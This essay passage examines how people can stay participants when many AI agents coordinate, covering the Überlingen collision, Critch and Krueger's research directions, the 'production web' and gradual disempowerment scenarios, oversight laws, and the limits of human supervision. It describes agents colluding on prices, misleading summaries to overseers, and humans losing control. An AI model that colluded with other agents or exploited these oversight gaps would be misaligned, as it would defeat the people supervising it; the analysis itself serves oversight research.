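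Überlingen partly fits this pattern. The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's decision to follow it rather than TCAS as the immediate causes. It also listed systemic causes, including contradictory rules about TCAS and managers who had for years let one controller work alone at night. Swissinfo's headline, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, names only the people closest to the accident, although the article adds that the air traffic control company, Skyguide, was partly to blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised Skyguide more widely than anyone else. A thorough investigation can direct blame to those who designed the arrangement, though this one took nearly two years.

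Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar case about public agencies. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

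This objection applies only to weak forms of inclusion. It has little force when the participant can see the plan, has time to judge it and can change it. But a firm can describe a weak form in the same words as a strong one. Outsiders could ask for evidence, such as the share of planted harmful plans that the participant refused, or the number of plans that changed after the participant objected. Until a firm can produce such figures, it shouldn't treat a person's presence as a reason to give its agents more freedom.

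### Whose person?

Even an attentive and powerful participant represents somebody in particular. Suppose saline is scarce across a region and the agents of ten hospitals coordinate to share it. The only human in the protocol is the buyer from the largest hospital, who can veto every plan until that hospital gets more than its share. The agents would be listening to a person, as Critch and Krueger wanted, but patients at the other nine hospitals would be worse off.

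On a larger scale, a few people could use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else. People who wanted to seize or abuse power have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse. AI systems that did this work and obeyed a small group would remove that obstacle. This could be a disaster for everyone else, though it would not be runaway coordination, because the group could still redirect the agents. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated the concentration of power as a more severe risk than interacting AI agents. If they are right, making groups of agents easier for their owners to direct could reduce the risk from interacting agents but increase the more severe risk of concentrated power.

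Persuasive AI could strengthen this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those who can afford the most capable systems may gain more influence. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models generate arguments for. A participant who sincerely represented patients might therefore hear only the arguments those companies allowed.

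Excluding people from the protocol wouldn't solve this, because the owners of an AI-only group would still choose its goals. In the saline example, the largest hospital could write the agents' instructions and get the same result without a veto. It would help more to include people with conflicting interests, such as a second hospital's buyer and a patients' representative, and to require more than one of them to agree. Each extra veto would cause more delay and block more good plans, and somebody would have to decide who deserved a place. The objection therefore counts against a single participant who answers to one side, and against any claim that one participant protects humanity as a whole, but not against human participation in general.

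### Rules written beforehand

The ten hospitals could instead agree in advance to divide scarce saline according to the number of emergency patients, publish the rule, and leave the deliveries to their agents. No buyer would have a veto, and the rule would apply to the largest hospital too. More generally, people could set the rules and limits beforehand, and AI systems could coordinate within them and check one another.

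Several researchers and institutions support parts of this proposal. The BFU wanted a fixed rule to override the controller in an emergency. *Institutional AI*, the 2026 study of firms run by language models, gave a simulated market a public set of rules and a program that penalised signs of collusion. Severe collusion became much rarer, while a written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on formal specifications and on containment, neither of which requires AI systems to model people. Critch and Krueger themselves hoped powerful AI systems might keep each other in check.

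Written rules avoid several of the problems above. A spending limit works at machine speed, and agents can't get around it through persuasion or by learning what appeals to a reviewer. Everyone affected by a published rule can also inspect it, which may not be true of a private veto.

But Überlingen is evidence against relying on rules as well as against relying on people. The rules about TCAS conflicted. Some international documents let pilots decide whether to follow its advice. The Russian operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in preventing collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The crew had no clear rule for what to do when a controller and TCAS disagreed.

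Rules also omit things their authors didn't think of. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem with their own approach, because a written goal usually leaves out something people care about. If the hospitals divide saline by number of emergency patients, they may forget the people who need it for dialysis. The agents would keep following the rule until someone with the authority to change it noticed. Other AI systems might notice first, but systems that make the same mistakes or collude are poor checks on each other, and only people can give a new rule legitimacy.

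Rules and human participants can each compensate for some of the other's weaknesses. The hospitals could set spending limits, minimum stocks and a maximum length for agents' messages, and still hold a weekly meeting where buyers and a patients' representative help make the plan and can change the rules. The BFU's recommendations after Überlingen divided decisions in a similar way. Pilots were to obey TCAS in the final seconds, and Zurich was to have at least two controllers on duty at all times to make the earlier decisions.

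## Would competition push the human participant out?

The hospitals' weekly meeting takes up staff time and delays the agents, so a hospital that skipped it would save money and get its orders out sooner. If enough hospitals skipped it, the rest might have to follow. Critch and Krueger address this problem in Direction 29 of their report by looking for roles that nobody would gain from giving to a machine.

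They begin with Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. She learns that many other firms in her industry pay specialists who study how Google ranks pages and design blogs to rank well. Alice hires a specialist firm to handle her layout. When her ranking falls too far behind her competitors', she lets the firm choose the headlines as well. Eventually it writes whole posts, imitating those of more successful companies, and Alice no longer writes anything.

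Nobody forced Alice out, and each step made sense given what her competitors were doing. Another business replaced her, not software, so her story is about competition. AI is relevant because it could offer the same bargain in many more kinds of work.

### Programs that can read each other

Critch and Krueger make the idea of a stable role more precise by using program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program, the programs interact, and each player receives a payoff. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would gain by submitting a different one. Program equilibrium therefore concerns whether a player would gain by replacing the whole agent, rather than by changing strategy as in the better-known Nash equilibrium. The danger for a human participant is being replaced in this way.

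Suppose two hospitals decide each week whether to share spare saline or hoard it. If both share, each scores 3, and if both hoard, each scores 1. If only one shares, it scores 0 and the hoarder scores 5. Hoarding scores higher whatever the other hospital does, so both would normally hoard. Now suppose each hospital submits a program that shares if the other program is identical to itself and hoards otherwise. Both share and score 3. If one hospital switched to a program that always hoards, the other's program would hoard too and the first hospital's score would drop to 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

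This works because the programs can read each other, but a person has no code to submit. Critch and Krueger therefore define a human-compatible equilibrium (*H*, *P*, *Q*), where *H* is the person, *Q* is the AI system, and *P* is a program that models how the person makes decisions. *P* and *Q* must be in program equilibrium, and *P*'s play against *Q* must be an excellent prediction of how *H* would play against *Q*.

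Whether the person stays can depend on how accurately *Q* can predict them. Suppose *Q* shares its saline only when it is at least 95 percent certain that its partner will share too. It can be certain about a program whose code it can read. The buyer is just as willing to share, but the best available model predicts the buyer correctly only 90 percent of the time. *Q* therefore hoards, the buyer starts hoarding in response, and the buyer's hospital scores 1 a week. Replacing the buyer with a readable program would raise the score to 3.

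Critch and Krueger acknowledge that any program able to reach an equilibrium with *Q* might have to be very unlike a human being. They are still hopeful, because programs with different goals can cooperate if they can simulate each other or prove things about each other's future actions. But two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In 2019 Critch found a way around this problem for programs that prove theorems, and he and Krueger suggest trying something similar with models of people from cognitive science. They hope this would stop a cooperative machine economy from excluding people merely because human trustworthiness is hard to prove.

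Critch and Krueger warn that the same work might help people build groups of AI systems that are stable among themselves and bad for humans. A model that can be used to vouch for the buyer could also be used to predict which bad plans the buyer would approve, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant feared about human models.

### Slower, less accurate and harder to read

The saline example illustrates one of Critch and Krueger's three reasons why a human-compatible equilibrium might not exist. People can't produce a record of their internal processes for inspection, as a computer can, so others may trust them less. People may also make worse decisions than the software that would replace them, and they may be too slow.

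Adding a person can already make decisions worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, it usually lowered the score when the AI system alone outperformed the person alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models an extreme case. Workers act one after another, and an employer can replace one of them with an AI system that responds to the previous worker's effort. If the system imitates people perfectly and costs nothing to program, the employer always uses it to replace the last worker in the chain, who earns the most.

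That result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and real agents make mistakes and cost money. But people who sign off on other people's work tend to come at the end of a process and to be well paid, so replacing them may save the most in the places where a human participant matters most for safety.

The cost of being slow is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose each step of an order takes the agents 2 minutes and each human approval takes 30. If *a* is the share of steps that need approval, the process takes

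1 + *a* × 30/2

times as long as it would with no approvals.

| Steps needing approval | Average time per step | Time for 100 steps | Compared with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 percent | 3.5 minutes | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1.75 times as long |
| All | 32 minutes | 53 hours 20 minutes | 16 times as long |

A firm that requires human approval for every step would take 16 times as long to finish an order as rivals that require none. If it requires approval for 5 percent of steps, it would take 1.75 times as long, which could still lose it most of its customers if they accept the first good offer. To take no more than 10 percent longer than its rivals, the firm could require approval for at most one step in 150.

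Faster agents make this worse. If each step takes 12 seconds and an approval still takes 30 minutes, requiring approval for 5 percent of the steps makes the process take 8.5 times as long as it would with no approvals. To get back down to 1.75 times, the firm would have to cut approvals to one step in 200. A person who keeps working at the same speed therefore makes a shrinking share of the decisions, even if the firm never decides to reduce their role.

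In many kinds of work, though, the delay matters less than the arithmetic suggests. Agents can work on other orders while one waits, so the firm's total output may hardly change. A hospital ordering for next week loses nothing if the plan takes six hours instead of three. Competition over speed probably threatens human participants mainly where being first wins the business, as in share trading.

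People also give up their role even when no competitor forces them to. Some Claude Code users, for example, have switched off its permission checks. Convenience may explain that better than competition.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story much like Alice's, but about the whole economy. Competing companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Firms that are mostly automated begin trading with each other in materials, construction and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

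The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

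Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. In the production web, a firm that keeps its human managers is under the same pressure to catch up.

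Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people also need to ease the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, recommends explaining such failures by looking at monopolies, regulation and unions rather than at what particular firms do.

Another of Critch's stories illustrates why including a person is of little use if that person has orders to do what the machine would have done anyway. Two countries each build a system to detect enemy attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate with full force if an attack seems to be under way. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies.

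Critics of the production web replied that its AI systems are simply misaligned in the usual sense. They saw no reason why a system that faithfully served its firm's shareholders would keep producing while those shareholders ran out of air. A loyal automated chief executive could explain the danger to its board and help negotiate a treaty with other firms. It could also invest as aggressively as its rivals and spend the proceeds on people, so looking after human interests might put it at very little disadvantage.

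Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to proceed without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. Critch accepted that supporting humanity takes few resources in the long run, but thought that firms that ignored human values could pull ahead quickly in the early stages.

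The disagreement therefore depends on how large that early advantage is and whether firms can agree to give it up. Neither side had measurements. Even if the critics are right, their answer protects people's share of the wealth but not their part in the decisions. Shareholders who live on the profits of an AI-only economy, like the buyer who finds the boxes on the loading dock, receive the results of decisions they didn't make.

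### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent.

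If AI systems do the work, most people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but firms could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, and possibly go extinct, without any sudden takeover.

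They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and competition is only one of the pressures they describe. A firm can copy an AI system, but each human expert needs years of training. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, with few equivalent costs for using AI. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. This loss of skill could undermine a human participant even if the protocol still includes one, because a buyer who has never done any buying would struggle to judge the agents' plan.

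Competition could push people out of coordination protocols even if AI systems never coordinated against them, so this isn't the same as runaway coordination. But it could lead to runaway coordination if firms removed people from protocols one at a time until only AI systems were left.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises this kind of account for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if, for example, people who had lost their wages stopped spending and investment in AI collapsed. The claim about oversight is also open to doubt because Kulveit and colleagues reason from firms' incentives and don't compare firms that supervise AI closely with firms that don't. They accept that people might stay rich through share ownership or redistribution but lose influence over what the economy does. Whether that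 would be a catastrophe depends on how much someone values control as well as comfort.

### Paying for a person

Critch and Krueger describe one game in which a machine could never replace a person, and they call it trivial. In it, the other party asks "Are you human?" and rewards only those who pass the check. They wonder whether any other kind of game would, in practice, keep a place for humans.

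Paying organisations to keep a human participant works only if the payment is worth more than the person costs. If waiting for its human buyer costs a hospital £40 an order, a supplier's £50 discount for orders with a human participant would keep the buyer in place, but a £30 discount wouldn't. Any check that a human took part would also need to establish what the person does. Otherwise the hospital could hire someone to pass the check and then type in whatever the AI agents suggested.

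### Laws that require a person

A law can also counter the competitive pressure to leave people out by penalising firms that do so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and those inside products covered by EU safety law.

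In July 2026, before these duties took effect, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for the products, a delay of 12 months. Tech Jack Solutions reported these dates before lawmakers adopted the change.

EU lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay, though it could look like an early case of one version of the production web, in which countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, which made it harder than expected for companies to comply. Lawmakers also wrote that they did not want to reduce the level of protection, and the postponed rules remain in law.

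Article 14 has a bigger limitation for Critch and Krueger's purposes. It concerns human overseers, not participants, so a protocol with only AI participants could satisfy a rule like this if people supervised it. The hospital's purchasing agents probably don't count as high-risk anyway.

California's law is more specific about what the person must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full text. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

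Suppose a program recommends dismissing a hospital porter for twelve absences, and a manager checks the records and finds that eight were approved leave. The employer must then set the recommendation aside. It must also tell employees in writing when it has relied primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss them, and give them the contact details of a person who can tell them more.

The rule covers every employer in the state, with a few exceptions, so no covered employer can lawfully gain an advantage by removing the manager. But breaking the rule might still save money, because the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $200 and one violation in ten is detected, an employer that skips the review saves $200 and faces an average penalty of $50. The deterrent could be stronger than this, because the state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and an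 employer that has used such a system must show that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may argue about when the duty applies.

Concerns about competition came up well before the law passed. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned against AI rules that it said could harm the state's competitiveness. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later removed workers' right to sue for damages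 under the new law.

*Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom said he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to notification duties for businesses using even the most innocuous tools. Competition is therefore too simple an explanation for why the law was weakened. Even so, the remaining human role is smaller than the one legislators first proposed.

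Other new California laws protect human roles in particular professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes one that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes another that stops lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. These laws come closer to requiring a human participant, because the professional has to do some of the thinking as well as review the result.

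The main duties in SB 947 and Article 14 don't apply yet, so there are no results on whether they keep people in place. Even if they do, Green's study of 41 oversight policies gives reason to doubt that a legally required person makes anyone safer.

### Liability, customers and agreements

Other ways of keeping a place for the human participant have even less evidence behind them. Making firms pay for the harm their agents do would give them a reason to keep someone who prevents it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports this with a theoretical model. It argues that arrangements with a human in the loop are unstable, because the supply of people who can check AI work can't grow as fast as the work itself. Firms are then tempted to have AI check AI, although both may miss the same errors. The paper predicts that without shared ways of verifying work and a realistic price on liability,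 the economy will drift towards high measured output with little human control.

How well liability protects a human participant depends on how much harm that person prevents. Suppose a firm can save £50 an order by removing its human participant, and one order in 100 does £10,000 of harm to somebody else, an average of £100 an order. If the firm never has to pay for the harm, it gains by removing the person. If it has to pay in full, it gains by keeping someone who prevents 70 percent of the harm, because that person saves it £70 an order. Someone who prevents only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, saves it £13.60 an order, which is less than the £50 it would save by removing them.

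An automated check that prevented 89 percent of the harm for less money would replace either of them. Liability rewards whatever prevents harm most cheaply, so it protects people's role only as long as they add something machines can't. Liability also can't deter a firm from risking damage far greater than the firm could pay for.

Customers might prefer firms that keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already boycott companies and buy products that fit their values, but they expect this power to shrink if people come to have fewer resources relative to AI systems. Customers also need to know whether people are involved. Alice's readers had no obvious way of telling that she had stopped writing her blog, so they couldn't have rewarded her for continuing. When a purchasing agent chooses the supplier, a preference for human involvement counts only if someone has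 put it in the agent's instructions.

Critch put most of his hope in agreements among firms. If every firm in a market had a person approve 5 percent of the steps, none would lose customers to the others for being slow. But each would still be tempted to drop the approvals secretly and finish its orders in four-sevenths of the time. This is the saline problem again, except that the firms can't read each other's code, so they would need inspectors or some other way to check. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to work more slowly might look like collusion and might well harm customers.

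Unions are one kind of organisation with a reason to enforce such an agreement. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author. A union contract can waive the law's requirements only if it includes its own protection from algorithmic management. A union that covered a whole industry could hold every firm to the same terms, so none could undercut the others by removing people. But its first duty would be to protect its members' jobs, so it might defend a human role that slowed the work without making it safer.

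## How can a few people take part among many agents?

A law, a union contract or an agreement among firms might reserve a role for a person, but one person can't follow a large group of agents. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 15 seconds each, one person would need about 292 hours to read them all, or more than seven working weeks. If the agents sent them all during the three days of the attack, 13 people would have had to read for eight hours a day to keep up.

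*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts an adult's average reading speed at 238 words a minute, so a message of about 60 words takes 15 seconds to read. It also cites measurements in which coding agents wrote six to nine times as fast as people read. At that rate, one agent writing continuously can occupy at least six readers. A few people can take part in a large group only if a person or program chooses what reaches them.

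### Reports and questions

Critch and Krueger suggest arranging AI systems in a hierarchy. Their Direction 16, "Interpretable hierarchical reporting", covers the information passed upwards. They compare it to a chief executive with thousands of employees who meets only a few managers. The managers summarise the company's work in terms she understands and leave a limited number of decisions to her. She can ask for more detail, including about reports from further down.

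Suppose a national health service uses 1,000 purchasing agents. Each agent reports to an AI manager in charge of ten agents. That manager combines the ten reports into a shorter one and sends it to a higher-level manager responsible for 100 agents. The ten higher-level managers each send a page to the human buyer. If one page mentions an odd rise in spending on gloves, the buyer can ask for the reports it summarizes, down to the messages of the agent that placed the orders.

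To build such a system, Critch and Krueger would first let the agents learn which facts are worth reporting upward, then use human feedback and language-checking software to keep the reports readable. They don't know how to ensure that the reports reflect what happened rather than plausible "rationalizations".

Their motive is partly economic. They imagine AI systems making so many profitable deals that nobody can track the combined effect on pollution or resources. Without readable reports, a government would have to delay the deals until people could document them, or accept a growing risk of losing control. Cheaper supervision would make that choice easier and reduce the competitive pressure to leave people out.

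Direction 17, "Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning", covers how agents send questions up a hierarchy and learn from the answers. Suppose an agent buying gloves can find them only at a supplier it has never used. It asks its manager, which answers if it can and otherwise passes the question up. Supervisors can comment on only a small share of what the agents do, so the agents have to learn a great deal from each answer.

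People could answer these questions only at the top of the hierarchy, or at most or all levels. Critch and Krueger prefer the second arrangement because it keeps more people in work, maintains their skills and makes it clearer who is accountable. They compare it to financial audits. California requires every charity with gross revenue of at least $2 million to have an independent accountant audit it each year. The state's tax board would soon be overwhelmed if it tried to audit them all, but more auditing firms can open as the number of charities grows.

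Someone at the top who only reads reports is mainly an overseer. Someone in the middle, who answers questions from the agents below and sends questions up, is much closer to being a participant, because the agents below need those answers to continue.

At least one recent design, *OrchVis* (2025), deliberately puts a person at the top. An "orchestration agent" supervises the other agents and summarizes their work for that one person. The paper argues that people should lead at a strategic level rather than be treated as just another agent, because the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number. But a person in this position depends heavily on the summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

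### One person or 111

If each supervisor has ten subordinates, 1,000 agents need 100 supervisors, who need ten supervisors of their own, who need one more at the top. That makes 111 supervising places. In general, *N* agents with *s* subordinates per supervisor need about

(*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1)

supervising places. The health service could put a person in every place, or one person at the top and AI systems in the other 110. The table assumes that each person costs £300 a day.

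| Where the people are | People | Daily cost per agent | Most detailed material they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 1 | £0.30 | Reports that each cover 100 agents |
| Top two levels | 11 | £3.30 | Reports that each cover ten agents |
| Every level | 111 | £33.30 | The agents' own messages |

If the agents sent a total of 70,000 messages, each of the 100 people on the lowest supervising level would receive 700 and could read them all in just under three hours. A single person at the top would receive ten reports, each covering 7,000 messages, but might still be legally answerable for all 1,000 agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that accountability is under most strain when one or a few people are responsible for many agents.

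Each summary can also lose something important. Suppose an agent discovers that a supplier may be selling fake medicines, and each report that should pass on the warning has an 80 percent chance of including it. A person who reads the agent's own report sees the warning 80 percent of the time. A person at the top sees it only if the agent and both managers include it, which happens about 51 percent of the time.

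Even a hierarchy with all 111 people could miss behavior that spreads across branches. Suppose ten agents in ten different branches start copying each other's prices. Each low-level supervisor sees one agent behaving slightly oddly. Only the person at the top is responsible for all ten, and that person sees the least detail. Supervisors would need to talk to each other across branches to notice the pattern.

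Critch and Krueger list four problems that could stop such a hierarchy from reducing the risk of extinction:

- The institution employs too few people.
- The people can't understand the AI systems well enough.
- The people aren't motivated to think about disasters that have never happened before.
- The people have such worries but feel uncomfortable raising them.

Hiring more supervisors addresses the shortage of people but may do little to get them to raise concerns. If a junior supervisor has an unusual worry, several people may each have to risk looking foolish by passing it on before it reaches someone who can act on it.

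### How many agents can one person direct?

Ten subordinates per supervisor is an assumption. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) stresses the need to learn how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. In human organisations, the number of people a supervisor can oversee depends on the goal and the field.

Robotics researchers studied this long before language-model agents existed. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can control at once:

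fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, and interaction time is how long a person has to spend on the robot. A driver has to steer a car almost constantly, so nobody can drive two cars at once, but one person can look after many factory robots because each may run for months after a day of setup.

Interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to check which one needs help and remember what it was doing. Suppose a buyer needs 15 seconds per agent in the group to decide which one to help next, then two minutes to deal with that agent's problem. With four agents, each takes three minutes of attention and must work alone for 12 minutes. With eight, each takes four minutes and must work alone for 32 minutes. With 1,000, each would have to work alone for 175 days.

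A high fan-out can therefore result simply from people leaving the agents alone for a long time. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, a robot counted as active whenever it was moving. People also intervened before the robots needed help, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robots to handle it.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes an exercise that the defence research agency DARPA ran at a US Army training site in November 2021. One trained commander at a time directed a mix of drones and ground robots, and the commander's estimated workload reached overload in 3.2 percent of 12,181 measurements. The commander usually ordered a group of robots to do a task, such as surveying a building, and software could choose the robots. The team had also prepared mission plans in advance.

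Other people supported such commanders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme that divided the human work into five roles, including a "health engineer" who monitored the network and individual robots.

A person can be useful even when designers expect robots to manage alone. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground exploration contest that allowed one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the controls to reduce it.

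People can also struggle when the number of agents rises suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy changed little when a clip had two more drones than the one before, but fell when it had eight more. Watching simulated drones is much simpler than directing agents, but the finding is relevant because a company can start hundreds of software agents at once.

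Developers today run far fewer than 100 coding agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft, who most often ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum side by side ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. One developer couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window.

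Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the work, keeps records and shows which agents need attention. They had 16 developers work on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
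| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The changes in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. The tool helped people do more and notice more, but it didn't clearly help them change what the agents did, and that influence matters most for preventing runaway coordination. A larger study might find a small benefit. The developers didn't have to review the code, so we can learn little from the results about how many errors they missed.

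These figures may also be too optimistic for agents that coordinate with each other. Eleven of the 14 developers interviewed divided the work so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. This made the agents easier to manage because it removed much of the coordination a human participant would have joined.

People miss many errors even when they supervise one agent, and they shouldn't be expected to do better with ten. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved the defect in 28 percent of the affected tasks in the first round and 51 percent in the second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that people felt confident while missing defects because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

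Survey evidence also suggests a limit of about three, but it is weaker because it counts tools rather than agents and relies on workers' own impressions. Fortune (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 American workers, who said they were more productive with up to three AI tools but much less productive with four or more. According to The Decoder, workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload.

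If each supervisor could handle only three subordinates, the health service would need 505 supervisors for its 1,000 agents, and using people for all of them would defeat most of the purpose of using agents. A hierarchy with people at every level is practical only if the agents can safely work alone for long periods, or if people handle a small part of the work.

### Rationing attention

Instead of reading everything, people could concentrate on certain actions, messages or times, or send an AI system in their place.

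| Design | What the person sees | What the person can decide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for irreversible actions | One proposed action at a time | Whether it goes ahead | Agents wait for answers |
| Random reading | Scattered messages | Nothing, without a right to reply or stop the agents | A fixed amount of reading |
| Fixed pauses | The plan so far | Changes to the plan | All the agents stop |
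| AI delegate | What the delegate passes on | The delegate's instructions | The delegate may misjudge the person's wishes |

In Critch and Krueger's example, a doctor needs consent from one patient, but a buyer with 1,000 agents would have many requests to review. If each agent took 100 actions a day and 0.8 percent of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, the buyer would receive 800 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 27 hours, which is more than three people could do in a working day and would make approval fatigue likely.

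*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. For example, if one buyer could properly judge 100 requests a day, the health service could run only 125 agents until it hired another buyer. This would reverse today's usual arrangement, in which people have to keep up with the agents.

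The choice of AI system also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed 39.2 percent human review and the second 29.6 percent. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

Asking before an irreversible action makes sense because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, the action may be impossible to undo. But some harm, such as the bandage shortage, builds up gradually without any irreversible step, so the buyer never receives a request.

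Random reading could catch gradual problems like this. If a person reads a share *p* of the messages, chosen at random, the chance of reading at least one of the *k* messages in a plan is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A person can read 1 percent of 70,000 messages in just under three hours. If a plan is spread over 100 of the messages, the person has a 63 percent chance of reading at least one of them. Reading 3 percent takes almost nine hours and raises the chance to 95 percent.

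A person could read one message and still not understand the plan, since a message like "Confirmed for Tuesday" could be about anything. If they needed at least three of the 100 messages to work out what was happening, reading 1 percent of messages at random would give them only about an 8 percent chance of doing so. Reading whole conversations would make each one easier to understand, but the person would see far fewer of them and might miss the plan entirely. Random reading also usually happens after the agents have sent the message, and possibly after they have acted on it.

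Fixed pauses give people time before the agents continue. The health service could stop all its purchasing agents for an hour after every eight hours of work, which would leave them idle one-ninth of the time. The plan would not change while people discussed it, but an hour is enough to read only 240 messages. That is about 1 percent of what the July agents would have sent in a day if they had spread their messages evenly over three days. People would still need summaries, and the pause would have to come before the damage.

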